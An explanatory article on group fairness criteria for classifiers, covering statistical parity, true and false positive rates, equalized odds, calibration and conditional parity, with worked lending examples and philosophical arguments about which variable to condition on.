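# Group fairness criteria and the variable they condition on: statistical parity, true and false positive rates, and equalized odds

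## Classifiers, labels and group rates

Group fairness criteria are statistical tests of whether a classifier gives its answers evenly across groups such as races or sexes. A classifier is a rule that gives a yes-or-no answer about each person. Banks use classifiers to help decide whom to lend to, employers whom to hire, and courts whom to hold in jail before trial. Researchers have proposed dozens of criteria. Most hold some fact about people fixed, such as whether they would actually repay a loan, and compare the answers across groups among people who share that fact. A classifier can pass one criterion and fail another, and much of the dispute over fairness in machine learning is about which fact to hold fixed.

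Lending and pretrial detention are the most common examples in this literature. Most research treats each as a yes-or-no decision, and the standard fairness definitions depend on that simplification. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) point out in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that a judge can release a defendant outright, set bail or order supervision, and that a loan officer sets the terms of a loan as well as deciding whether to approve it.

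### Scores, thresholds and outputs

X is the information available about a person, such as income, credit history or past convictions. A classifier is a function of X, and its output, Ŷ, is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The true label, Y, is the outcome its designers want to predict, and is also 1 or 0. For a loan, Y = 1 might mean that the applicant would repay. Nobody knows Y at the time of the decision, and the label later recorded in a database may differ from it. One reason is that a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

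Most classifiers compute Ŷ from a score R, a number that a model assigns to each person. Ŷ is 1 when R is above a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. The score can be very simple. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, gives the example of body mass index, a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres. A doctor who flags everyone with an index above 30 as at risk of diabetes is using a classifier, though not a very accurate one.

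The ideal score is the probability that Y = 1 given X, and the best classifier applies a threshold to it. If false positives and false negatives are equally bad, the classifier that makes the fewest errors on average is best, and it outputs 1 whenever this probability exceeds one half. If one kind of error is worse than the other, the threshold changes. For example, if a default costs a lender six times what a repaid loan earns, lending is profitable on average only when the probability of repayment, q, is greater than 6(1 − q), so q must exceed 6/7, or about 86%.

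The group attribute, A, records which group a person belongs to. It can be a single characteristic, such as race or sex, or a combination of several, with one value for each combination. Leaving A out of X does not make the outputs independent of A. Many ordinary facts correlate weakly with sex, for example, and a model given enough of them, such as a browsing history, can predict a person's sex quite accurately. The criteria therefore concern the classifier's outputs for each group, regardless of its inputs.

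### Two groups and one classifier

In a hypothetical example, 2,000 people apply for a loan, 1,000 from each of two groups. In Group 1, 600 applicants are qualified, meaning that they would repay, and in Group 2, 300 are. A classifier accepts 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified applicants in both groups. Each applicant falls into one of four cells of a confusion table, according to the true label (qualified or unqualified) and the classifier's output (accept or reject).

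| Cell | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (qualified, accepted) | 480 | 240 |
| False negatives (qualified, rejected) | 120 | 60 |
| False positives (unqualified, accepted) | 80 | 140 |
| True negatives (unqualified, rejected) | 320 | 560 |

The table counts applicants, who may differ from the wider groups they come from. A bank's marketing affects who applies for its loans, and police patrols affect who comes before a judge. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a model can satisfy a fairness criterion among the people it assesses even if the process that put them in the pool was unfair.

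All the usual rates are probabilities within a group, and most of them carry a further condition. P(E ∣ C), the probability of E given C, is the share of people with property C who also have property E:

P(E ∣ C) = P(E and C) / P(C)

The probability that a qualified applicant is accepted can differ from the probability that an accepted applicant is qualified. In group 1, 480 people are both qualified and accepted. They make up 80% of the 600 qualified applicants, so a qualified applicant has an 80% chance of getting a loan. They make up 85.7% of the 560 accepted applicants, so a loan has an 85.7% chance of going to someone who will repay it. A qualified applicant has reason to care about the first rate, and the bank about the second.

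| Rate | Definition within a group | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | P(Y = 1) | 600/1,000 = 60% | 300/1,000 = 30% |
| Selection rate | P(Ŷ = 1) | 560/1,000 = 56% | 380/1,000 = 38% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 1) | 480/600 = 80% | 240/300 = 80% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 0) | 80/400 = 20% | 140/700 = 20% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | P(Y = 1 ∣ Ŷ = 1) | 480/560 = 85.7% | 240/380 = 63.2% |

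This classifier looks even-handed in some rows of the table but not in others. Qualified applicants have the same chance of a loan in both groups, and so do unqualified ones. But group 1 receives 560 loans and group 2 only 380. One in seven of group 1's borrowers will default, compared with more than one in three of group 2's.

These gaps come entirely from the base rates. Write p for a group's base rate. Then

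selection rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

PPV = TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

The TPR is 0.8 and the FPR is 0.2 in both groups, so only p can differ. Group 2 has fewer qualified people to accept and more unqualified people to accept by mistake. The classifier wrongly accepts 20% of 700 people in Group 2, which is 140, and 20% of 400 in Group 1, which is 80.

The same facts can be written compactly in independence notation. U ⊥ V means that U and V are independent, so knowing V does not change the probabilities of U. Conditional independence, U ⊥ V ∣ W, means that this holds among people who share a value of W, for every value of W. In the example, 47% of all applicants get a loan, but the rate is 56% in one group and 38% in the other, so Ŷ and A are not independent. Among qualified applicants, the chance of getting a loan is 80% in both groups, and among unqualified applicants it is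 20% in both, so Ŷ ⊥ A ∣ Y holds. Swapping the label and the output gives Y ⊥ A ∣ Ŷ, which is false here because, among accepted applicants, the probability of repaying still depends on group.

### Calibration

The PPV pools everyone above the threshold, whereas calibration is a property of the score and does not depend on the threshold. A score is calibrated across groups if, at each value of the score, the same share of people in every group have label 1. In symbols, P(Y = 1 ∣ R = r, A = a) is the same for every group a, at every score r. Many writers also require this share to equal the score, so that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 have label 1. This adds little to the definition, since *Classification* proves that renaming the score values is enough to meet the requirement.

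Suppose a model gives a score of 0.7 to 800 members of group 1, of whom 560 are qualified, and to 200 members of group 2, of whom 140 are qualified. It gives a score of 0.2 to the other 200 members of group 1, of whom 40 are qualified, and to the other 800 members of group 2, of whom 160 are qualified. The score is calibrated, since in each group 70% of the people who score 0.7 and 20% of those who score 0.2 are qualified. A bank that sets the threshold at 0.5 gets a PPV of 70% in both groups, but it accepts 93% of the qualified applicants in group 1 and 47% of those in group 2.

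Fitted models can show a milder version of this pattern. In the online tutorial *Group Fairness Metrics*, a logistic regression (a standard model that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability) predicts hiring decisions in an invented data set. Its PPV is fairly similar across groups, at 77% for women, 81% for men and 82% for non-binary applicants. Its TPR varies more, at 74%, 81% and 64% respectively. The 64% is uncertain because only 14 of the 102 non-binary applicants in the test data had label 1, and the model missed five of them. One more miss would have lowered the rate by seven percentage points.

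### When a positive output is a burden

"Positive" means only the value 1. In lending, an output of 1 normally benefits the applicant by granting the loan. A false negative is then an applicant who would have repaid but is turned down, and a false positive is a loan to someone who defaults, which costs the bank money. In pretrial detention, an output of 1 means jail, and a label of 1 means that the defendant would commit a crime or fail to appear in court if released. A false positive is then a person in jail who would have done neither.

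The coding can vary even within one field. Models of credit risk often use 1 for default, which reverses the meaning of both errors and, as *Classification* notes, causes frequent confusion. Recoding the two-group example this way changes no decisions. The TPR becomes the share of would-be defaulters whom the bank rejects, which is still 80% in both groups. The PPV becomes the share of rejected applicants who would have defaulted, which is 72.7% in group 1 (320 of 440) and 90.3% in group 2 (560 of 620). Under the old coding, group 2 had the lower PPV.

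### From test fairness to machine learning

Most of these comparisons first arose in research on educational and employment tests. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace that research to the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which raised the question of whether such tests discriminated on grounds the Act forbade. Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, called a test biased for a subgroup if its predictions are consistently too high or too low for that subgroup's members. At two of the three colleges she studied, she found no significant difference between Black and white students. At the third, the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned. Later proposals concerned how an institution uses a test. This is separate from whether the test is biased, since, as Flaugher (1973) observed in *The New Definitions of Test Fairness in Selection*,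 one can use a biased test fairly and an unbiased test unfairly. Robert Thorndike proposed in 1971 that groups' selection rates should be proportional to their success rates. Cole, in *Bias in Selection*, proposed that applicants who could succeed should have the same chance of selection in every group, which is equality of TPRs. In one of her hypothetical cases, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places, and a given test score predicts the same performance in both groups, but minority applicants score lower on average. Selecting the applicants with the highest predicted performance admits 4.5% of the minority group, while Thorndike's rule admits 13.3% and Cole's admits 16.4%. In 1976 Petersen and Novick considered equal TPRs together with equal true negative rates, the combination that computer scientists now call equalized odds. Work on such definitions then all but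 stopped, because they conflicted and there was no agreed way to choose among them. Lewis (1979), in *A Comparison of Three Models for Determining Test Fairness*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, found no compelling statistical reason to prefer any of the three models and left the choice to the goals of the testing agency.

Computer scientists took up the same questions in the 2010s, with classifiers in place of tests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the field grew rapidly after a 2016 controversy over COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. That same year, Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro published equalized odds and Cole's criterion, which they called "equality of opportunity". Proofs that several criteria cannot all hold at once followed in 2017, although Richard Darlington had proved a similar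 result for tests in 1971. Also in 2017, Ritov, Sun and Zhao showed in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning* that many of the new definitions were special cases of a single definition.

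## The general definition and the choice of auxiliary variable

That definition, conditional parity, is based on how people complain of discrimination. A woman who says that her consulting firm underpays women is comparing herself with men in the same position, and does not object to the firm paying senior staff more. Ritov and colleagues conclude that a claim of discrimination has to specify both the group attribute, A, and the facts on which the decision-maker may differentiate. The auxiliary variable, Z, stands for those facts, which in this example are people's positions.

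An output satisfies conditional parity given Z = z if, among people with that value of Z, it has the same distribution in every group. For a yes-or-no output, this means that

P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ A = a, Z = z) = P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ A = b, Z = z) for all groups a and b

An output satisfies conditional parity given Z if the equation holds for every value z of Z. In independence notation, this is Ŷ ⊥ A ∣ Z. If the output is a score or a price, its whole distribution, not just its average, must be the same across groups for each z.

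Each standard criterion follows from a choice of Z and of the values of Z for which the definition must hold. The last column applies the criteria to the loan classifier that accepts 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified applicants in both groups.

| Z | Values of Z that count | Must be equal in every group | Criterion | Loan example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ A = a) | Statistical parity | Fails (56%, 38%) |
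| Y | 1 | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 1, A = a) | TPR parity | Holds (80%, 80%) |
| Y | 0 | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 0, A = a) | FPR parity | Holds (20%, 20%) |
| Y | 0 and 1 | Both of the rates above | Equalized odds | Holds |
| L, a set of legitimate grounds | All | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ L = l, A = a) | Conditional statistical parity | Depends on L |

Ritov and colleagues also derive counterfactual versions, which compare the outputs that people would have received as members of different groups. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) extends the first and last rows to classifiers with more than two possible answers, where each answer must be equally common in every group.

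*Testing Group Fairness via Optimal Transport Projections* (Si, Murthy and colleagues, 2021) gives another general definition, which multiplies each person's output by a weight and requires the average over the population to be zero. For TPR parity, the weight is 1/P(A = 1, Y = 1) for a qualified person in group 1, −1/P(A = 2, Y = 1) for a qualified person in group 2, and 0 for everyone else. The average is then the difference between the two TPRs. Other weights give the other criteria, except for conditional statistical parity, which this definition does not cover because the weights depend only on group and label.

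Real classifiers almost never have exactly equal rates, so Ritov and colleagues add a tolerance, ε. An output satisfies ε-conditional parity given Z = z if the distance between any two groups' distributions is at most ε. For a yes-or-no output, the natural distance is the difference between the groups' rates. The loan classifier therefore satisfies statistical parity with any ε of 0.18 or more, and equalized odds with ε = 0. The definition does not specify how large ε may be. It also does not distinguish a real gap from chance variation in the sample, so Si and colleagues built a statistical test to do that.

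Ritov and colleagues applied their definition to car insurance in California, where the output is a price. Their data set contained 98,441 quotes for one imaginary driver, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit and no accidents, and only her zip code varied. The group attribute was the share of minority residents in the zip code. Z was the zip code's risk, measured by liability claim payouts per insured car. For seven of the nine insurers, including Progressive, quotes still varied with the minority share among zip codes of equal risk. When the researchers replaced the minority share with a yes-or-no indicator for areas that the state classes as underserved, they no longer detected a difference in Progressive's quotes. A coarse grouping can hide unequal treatment inside each group. The risk measure was also imperfect because it covered all drivers in a zip code, not just those with the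 teacher's profile.

### Further processing of the output

Conditional parity survives any later step that uses only the output. Suppose that a score R satisfies conditional parity given Z, and that a bank turns scores into decisions by a rule that uses neither group nor Z. Let k(r) be the chance that someone with score r gets a loan. It is 0 or 1 if the bank applies a threshold, and may lie in between if the bank also draws lots. Among people in group a with Z = z, the share who get a loan is

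Σ k(r) × P(R = r ∣ A = a, Z = z), summed over all scores r

The bank's rule makes k(r) the same for everyone with score r, and parity makes the second factor the same in every group. The sum is therefore the same in every group.

Decisions based on a score with conditional parity therefore satisfy it at every threshold. Parity at one threshold is a much weaker property. For example, if half of group 1 scores 0.9 and half 0.1, while half of group 2 scores 0.6 and half 0.4, a threshold of 0.5 selects 50% of each group, but a threshold of 0.7 selects 50% of group 1 and nobody from group 2. Ritov and colleagues suggest transforming the input features until they satisfy conditional parity, because any model that uses only those features inherits it.

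The proof does not cover a loan officer who considers the score together with the applicant's address, or a system that combines several classifiers. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) shows that classifiers that are fair separately can be unfair in combination. In one example, an employer bids to show a job advertisement to every qualified person, and a grocery service bids to reach everyone who wants deliveries. Each treats men and women alike, given its own Z. But if the grocery service always bids more, and 60% of qualified women and 30% of qualified men want deliveries, 40% of qualified women see the job advertisement, compared with 70% of qualified men. Dwork and Ilvento propose choosing one advertiser at random for each person and running only that advertiser's classifier. If each advertiser has an even chance, half of the qualified people of each sex see the job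 advertisement.

### The gap in selection rates

A group's selection rate is an average of its rates at each value of Z, weighted by how common that value is in the group:

P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ A = a) = Σ P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ A = a, Z = z) × P(Z = z ∣ A = a), summed over all z

Under conditional parity, the first factor is the same in every group, so it equals P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Z = z). Subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's gives

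gap = Σ P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Z = z) × [P(Z = z ∣ A = 1) − P(Z = z ∣ A = 2)]

In the loan example, with Z = Y, this is 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.3) + 0.2 × (0.4 − 0.7) = 0.24 − 0.06 = 0.18, the difference between 56% and 38%.

If Z has the same distribution in both groups, every bracket is zero and parity given Z implies statistical parity, but otherwise it generally does not. For example, the loan classifier satisfies equalized odds exactly but misses statistical parity by 18 percentage points. Graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973 are the best-known real case in which overall and conditional comparisons led to different conclusions.

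Statistical parity does not imply parity given Z either. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a firm, and half of each group apply for engineering jobs and half for sales jobs. For engineering, the firm hires 40 of the 50 men and 10 of the 50 women. For sales, it hires 10 of the 50 men and 40 of the 50 women. The firm hires 50% of men and 50% of women overall, so it satisfies statistical parity. But it hires 80% of the men who apply for engineering jobs and only 20% of the women, so it does not satisfy parity given the type of job.

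When parity given Z fails, Z may still explain part of the gap in acceptance rates. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) describes a method by Kamiran and colleagues for calculating that part. At each value of Z, the method averages the two groups' acceptance rates and multiplies the average by the difference between the shares of each group with that value. It then adds the results. Suppose 60% of native applicants and 20% of immigrants have a degree. A bank accepts 70% of natives and 50% of immigrants with degrees, and 40% of natives and 20% of immigrants without them. The overall rates are 58% and 26%, a gap of 32 points. Education explains 0.6 × (0.6 − 0.2) + 0.3 × (0.4 − 0.8) = 0.12, or 12 points. The remaining 20 points are unexplained, which matches the 20-point gap at each level of education.

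However, an unexplained gap of zero does not prove parity at each value of Z. The unexplained part is the sum of the gaps at each value, weighted by the average of the two groups' shares at that value, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel. This happens at the firm that hires engineers and sales staff, where the explained and unexplained parts are both zero.

On real data, the choice of Z can change the size of a disparity considerably. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, studied 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. With nothing held fixed, the odds of a frisk (the chance of a frisk divided by the chance of none) were about 1.7 times as high for Black and Hispanic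 people as for white people. The ratio was about 1.2 when the analysis held fixed nearly everything that officers recorded before the frisk, and about 2 when it held fixed only the estimated probability that the person had a weapon.

The ratio rose because the white people whom police stopped were more likely to be armed. An estimated 2.7% of them had weapons, compared with 1.5% of Black people and 1.7% of Hispanic people stopped. The gap formula implies that white people would have had the higher frisk rate if officers had frisked people according to risk alone. The ratio of 1.2 is misleading because it holds fixed factors such as "furtive movements", which officers often recorded. These correlate with race but predict weapons poorly, and holding them fixed treats them as a good reason for a frisk. The estimates of risk could be wrong if officers noticed things they did not record. But the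 disparity remained when Jung and colleagues allowed for an unrecorded factor that tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon.

### When Z contains every input

Any rule that ignores group satisfies conditional parity when Z is X, all the information that the classifier uses. Such a rule treats everyone with the same X alike, so P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ A = a, X = x) is the same in every group, however strongly X stands in for group. Suppose a bank lends to everyone in the north of a city and to nobody in the south, and 90% of group 1 but only 10% of group 2 live in the north. The selection rates are 90% and 10%. Within each neighbourhood, however, both groups have the same rate, 100% in the north and 0% in the south, so the bank satisfies parity conditional on neighbourhood. US lenders once refused mortgages in minority neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining, and a test that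 held neighbourhood fixed would have found no discrimination.

A similar problem arises when Z contains only the disputed input. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court considered a company that required a high-school diploma for promotion, which made far fewer Black employees eligible. The Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance and ruled the requirement illegal. Jung and colleagues, drawing on the legal scholar Ian Ayres, explain that comparing employees with the same education would have hidden the harm the Court was trying to assess.

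Jung and colleagues measured how much such a test can miss by simulating ten million police stops. In the simulation, the chance of a frisk depended on recorded circumstances and never on race. As expected, frisk rates were comparable across races when the circumstances were held fixed. But among people equally likely to have a weapon, the odds of a frisk were 1.6 times as high for Black people and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic people as for white people.

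Adding variables to Z weakens the test well before Z contains all of them. In an experiment in *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification* (2018), the average discrimination score fell as more variables were held fixed. The comparisons also became less reliable because each one covered fewer people. The highest score, 0.778, came from a set of 11 people.

Leaving Z empty does not ensure fairness, because groups can differ in ways that properly affect a decision. Someone therefore has to decide which variables belong in Z, and a variable's correlation with group membership is not enough to decide this. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) gives the example of predicting salaries. Working hours and being a husband or wife may both correlate with sex, but only working hours are a reasonable basis for pay. *Compatibility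 of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) reports one proposal that legal or domain experts choose the variables and another that courts choose them case by case.

### Z as the basis of people's claims

Philosophers have proposed that Z should contain whatever gives people equal claims to the benefit. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, call this the justifier, J. It might be need, responsibility or merit, depending on one's theory of justice. Their principle is that people with the same J should have the same expected benefit or harm, U, in every socially salient group, meaning every group whose membership shapes how people deal with one another in many settings. If U is the output Ŷ, then expected U is P(Ŷ = 1), and the principle becomes conditional parity with Z = J.

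Each criterion then implies a view about who has a claim to what. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023) work out these views in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*. Statistical parity has no justifier, so everyone's claim is equal. Under conditional statistical parity, claims depend on the chosen attributes, and under equalized odds they depend on the true label. A bank that adopts TPR parity assumes that only applicants who would repay have a claim to a loan, and that it can ignore how its decisions affect the other applicants.

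Loi and colleagues apply their principle to a city that gives families cash to keep children in school. They assume that a child deserves the money if and only if he or she would otherwise leave early. J is then the true label, U is the money, and fairness requires equalized odds. They acknowledge that if Black children are more likely to leave school, the white children who receive money will, on average, have needed it less than the Black children who receive it. They accept this counterintuitive result because every criterion they consider has one.

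This account has several premises that often fail, including that a positive output benefits everyone equally. Baumann and colleagues describe a cancer drug that cures patients but gives some of them serious side effects. A patient loses no healthy years if cured without side effects, 0.4 from a year of untreated cancer, and 0.8 if cured with side effects. Treatment helps, on average, only if the chance of avoiding side effects is above 50%. A patient whose chance is 30% can expect to lose 0.56 healthy years with treatment and 0.4 without it. Suppose a hospital treats everyone above 50%, and a smaller share of minority patients is above that threshold. To achieve statistical parity, the hospital would have to treat minority patients whom the drug is likely to harm, or withhold it from majority patients whom it is likely to help.

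The example also casts doubt on the premise that people with equal claims should always receive equal benefits. If the only way to equalize two groups is to make both worse off, many philosophers would reject equality as the goal. Baumann and colleagues therefore allow other goals, such as making the worst-off group as well off as possible or bringing every group up to a minimum. Conditional parity cannot express these goals because it only compares groups with each other.

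A further premise is that fairness depends on group averages. The philosopher John Broome argued that when people have equally strong claims to something that they cannot all have, each person should have the same chance of getting it. Equalized odds requires far less. If a classifier gives four-fifths of the qualified applicants in each group a 100% chance of acceptance and the rest no chance, it still satisfies TPR parity. Loi and colleagues defend the weaker requirement by arguing that no imperfect procedure can treat all equally deserving people alike. In their view, if a court acquits more innocent people born on odd dates than on even ones, some people suffer an injustice, but the procedure may still be fair. They consider it unfair for a court to convict 30% of innocent Black men and 20% of innocent white men, even if something other than race causes the difference.

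They support this view mainly by appealing to an intuition that not everyone shares. Beigang, another philosopher, considers an algorithm that makes more false positives among young people, and therefore in an ethnic group with more young members. He regards the algorithm as fair to the ethnic group. Loi and colleagues disagree, provided that the link between age and ethnicity is a lasting feature of the society. The disagreement is over whether Z should include age as well as the true label, because the algorithm passes if age is included and fails otherwise.

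The account clarifies what is at issue when people disagree about Z, but it does not determine which Z is right. Loi and colleagues take J from the user's theory of justice, and they present their principle as necessary but not sufficient for fairness. A lottery in which everyone has the same chance satisfies conditional parity for any Z, even when it gives the money to children who do not need it. The principle also assumes that someone can observe J, which is doubtful when the recorded label is biased.

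### Calibration and equal PPV

Every criterion in the table compares outputs across groups. Equal PPV instead compares labels across groups among people given the output 1, and calibration compares labels among people with the same score. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that this reverses the conditioning in equalized odds, which compares outputs among people with the same label.

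Equal PPV requires replacing the output with the label in the definition of conditional parity, because no choice of Z turns conditional parity of the output into equal PPV. Setting Z = Ŷ produces a test that every classifier passes, since everyone being compared then has the same output. The definition by Ritov and colleagues allows the replacement because it applies to any random variable, and *Measuring Database Unfairness via Dependency Quantification Under Differential Privacy* (2026) lists equal PPV alongside statistical parity as an independence statement. But criteria formed this way behave differently from the ones in the table.

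For example, further processing of a score can destroy its calibration. The calibrated score that takes only the values 0.7 and 0.2 gave both groups a PPV of 70% at a threshold of 0.5. If the bank lowers the threshold to 0.1, it accepts everyone, and the PPV falls to each group's base rate, 60% in group 1 and 30% in group 2. The PPVs now differ because the bank accepts people with both scores, and the two groups contain them in different proportions.

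Groups with equal PPVs can also have unequal TPRs, as with that score, and the difference can be extreme. Loi and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Robert Long, in which a teacher grades 303 papers by Buddhist students and 303 by Muslim students. The teacher gives an A to three of the Buddhists and 300 of the Muslims, and a B to everyone else. In both groups, two-thirds of the As and two-thirds of the Bs are correct. But the teacher gives an A to only 2 of the 102 papers by Buddhists that deserve one, compared with 200 of the 201 by Muslims.

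The justifier account can accommodate equal PPV only if the output and the label swap roles, so that the output justifies unequal treatment and the label is the benefit. Loi and colleagues illustrate this with a company that advises amateur drivers whether they can safely take part in a motor race. They assume that drivers who race on the company's advice deserve to survive, and that those who race against it have no comparable claim. Fairness then requires that the drivers the company advises to race survive at the same rate in every group. They admit that this theory of justice is "ad hoc". In lending, the same reading would mean that the bank's decision determines what applicants deserve, and that the benefit to them is repaying the loan rather than getting it.

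## Conditioning on nothing: statistical parity

Statistical parity conditions on nothing and requires the same selection rate in every group (Ŷ ⊥ A). Testing for it takes only a list of decisions and each person's group. A bank can run the test the day it makes its loan decisions, years before it learns who repaid.

The shortfall from parity can be measured as a difference or a ratio. The loan classifier that accepts 56% of group 1 and 38% of group 2 has a difference of 18 percentage points and a ratio of 38/56, or 0.68. Exact parity means a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1, but the two measures can rank unequal classifiers differently. An employer that hires 2% of men and 1% of women has a difference of one point and a ratio of 0.5, while one that hires 60% of men and 50% of women has a difference of ten points and a ratio of 0.83. The ratio, unlike the difference, also depends on whether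 one compares acceptance rates or rejection rates. If 98% of men and 96% of women pass a first interview, the difference is two points for both pass and failure rates, but the ratio is 0.98 for pass rates and 0.5 for failure rates, since women fail twice as often as men.

For a score, parity means R ⊥ A, so every threshold must select the same share of each group. Equal averages don't guarantee this. In the earlier example, one group is split between scores of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other between 0.6 and 0.4. Both groups average 0.5, but a threshold of 0.7 selects members of only the first. A bank can guarantee parity by replacing each score with the applicant's percentile within their group, because percentiles have the same distribution in every group, but this requires the bank to use each applicant's group in its decision.

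### Accepting 450 people from each group

Suppose the bank in the two-group example switches to a classifier that accepts 450 of the 1,000 applicants in each group.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, accepted | 420 | 270 |
| Qualified, rejected | 180 | 30 |
| Unqualified, accepted | 30 | 180 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 370 | 520 |
| Selection rate | 450/1,000 = 45% | 450/1,000 = 45% |
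| TPR | 420/600 = 70% | 270/300 = 90% |
| FPR | 30/400 = 7.5% | 180/700 = 25.7% |
| PPV | 420/450 = 93.3% | 270/450 = 60% |

The classifier satisfies statistical parity exactly, but every other rate in the table differs between the groups. Some of this difference is unavoidable. Group 1 has 600 qualified applicants for 450 loans, so the bank has to turn away at least 150 of them. Group 2 has only 300 qualified applicants for its 450 loans, so at least 150 of those loans go to people who will default.

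The old classifier, which accepted 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified applicants in both groups, made 400 mistakes. The new one makes 420, and they affect different people. The bank now rejects 180 qualified applicants in group 1, up from 120, and 30 in group 2, down from 60. A qualified member of group 1 now has a 30% chance of rejection, three times that of a qualified member of group 2. Anyone who defends parity here has to explain why that person has no decisive complaint, and there are three main ways to do so.

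### Equal claims

The simplest defence of statistical parity is that qualifications do not matter, because everyone has the same claim to the good being allocated. Public school places are a plausible case. Suppose 300 children from one neighbourhood and 200 from another apply for 100 places, and no child has a better claim than any other. Neighbourhood should then not affect a child's chances, so both neighbourhoods should have the same expected selection rate. A lottery achieves this by giving every child a one-in-five chance.

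The lottery does more than parity requires, since a school that admits 20% of the children from each neighbourhood also satisfies parity if it picks those whose parents donate the most. The argument therefore supports parity as a minimum, and anyone who accepts Broome's view that equal claims call for equal chances will also want the lottery. The premise of equal claims is also hard to extend to loans or skilled jobs, where most people think that applicants who are better able to repay or do the work have a better claim.

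### Missing or unreliable labels

Another defence accepts that qualifications matter but doubts that anyone can measure them. An employer filling a new kind of job has no records of who does it well, so it can calculate a selection rate but not a TPR. But being able to calculate the selection rate does not make it the right rate to equalize. The defence also needs a reason to think the groups are equally qualified.

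Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, reconstruct such an argument from work by Sorelle Friedler and colleagues. Friedler's framework separates the abilities an employer cares about, such as sales skill, from the evidence it has, such as CVs and test scores. The "what you see is what you get" view holds that the evidence reflects ability equally well in every group. The opposing view holds that measurement bias makes the groups look more different than they are. Hertweck and colleagues derive a rule from the framework: statistical parity should be used if and only if there is measurement bias and the groups are in fact equal in ability.

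Both conditions are necessary. Suppose that 60% of group 1 and 50% of group 2 could do a job well, but a biased test passes 60% of group 1 and 30% of group 2. The test exaggerates a real difference, and hiring equal shares of the two groups would overcorrect for the bias. If the test is instead accurate, hiring equal shares means treating people of similar ability differently because of their group.

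Even when both conditions hold, parity guarantees only the right number of people from each group. If a test scores everyone in group 2 ten points too low, it still ranks them correctly within the group, and an employer that takes the top 45% of each group will choose the right people. If the scores are too low only for those who took the test in a second language, the employer will pass over some of the best candidates in group 2 in favour of weaker ones.

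### Unjust causes of unequal base rates

The most ambitious defence of statistical parity applies even when the label is accurate. The argument is that groups can differ in ability because of injustice, and that a decision should not pass on the effects. Hertweck and colleagues develop it by adding an earlier stage, people's innate potential, to Friedler's framework. They use "life's bias" for everything that turns equal potential into unequal ability, such as differences in schools and in parents' income and connections.

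They take an example from Reuben Binns, in which women have repaid loans less often than men. One possible reason is that lenders have given men more time to pay, which is measurement bias. Another is that women are more often single parents, which makes repayment harder. This is life's bias. Women are responsible for neither. If it is unfair for people to be disadvantaged by things they are not responsible for, the second cause seems to need correcting as much as the first. If men and women also have the same innate potential, it follows that a lender should accept them at equal rates.

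However, probably not all of life's bias is unjust. Luck egalitarians, who object to any inequality that people are not responsible for, will think most of it is, since two groups with the same potential seem unlikely to differ on average through free choice alone. Some philosophers hold that parents do no injustice by reading to their children at bedtime, even if this raises their children's test scores and is more common in some cultures than in others. John Rawls accepted inequalities that come from unequal talent and motivation, provided that social class does not influence them and that institutions work to the greatest benefit of the worst off. Hertweck and colleagues therefore narrow the rule to say that parity is appropriate if and only if the groups have equal potential and either measurement bias or *unjust* life's bias separates them. People who agree on all the facts can still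 disagree about whether this condition holds.

Hertweck and colleagues also argue that even the narrower rule has exceptions in both directions, and that whether group differences are just does not by itself settle whether to use parity. The cancer drug example from Baumann and colleagues shows one way the rule can fail. Even if poverty and poor medical care caused minority patients to face more side effects, treating more of them to achieve parity would still be likely to harm some of them. An unjust cause is a reason to help the group, but raising its selection rate may be the wrong way to help.

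### Careless selection in one group

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues raised the two best-known objections to parity in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012). Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, repeat both and call parity "seriously flawed".

One objection is that parity permits a decision-maker to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in another. Suppose the bank makes 300 loans in each group. In group 1 it picks 300 qualified applicants. In group 2 it picks at random, which gives about 90 loans to qualified applicants and 210 to unqualified ones. Both selection rates are 30%, so the bank satisfies parity, even though it rejected about 210 qualified members of group 2 and lent to people who will default instead. Hardt and colleagues point out that this can happen without ill will, when a model has little or no training data on one group.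 The defaults would then look like evidence that group 2 is a bad risk.

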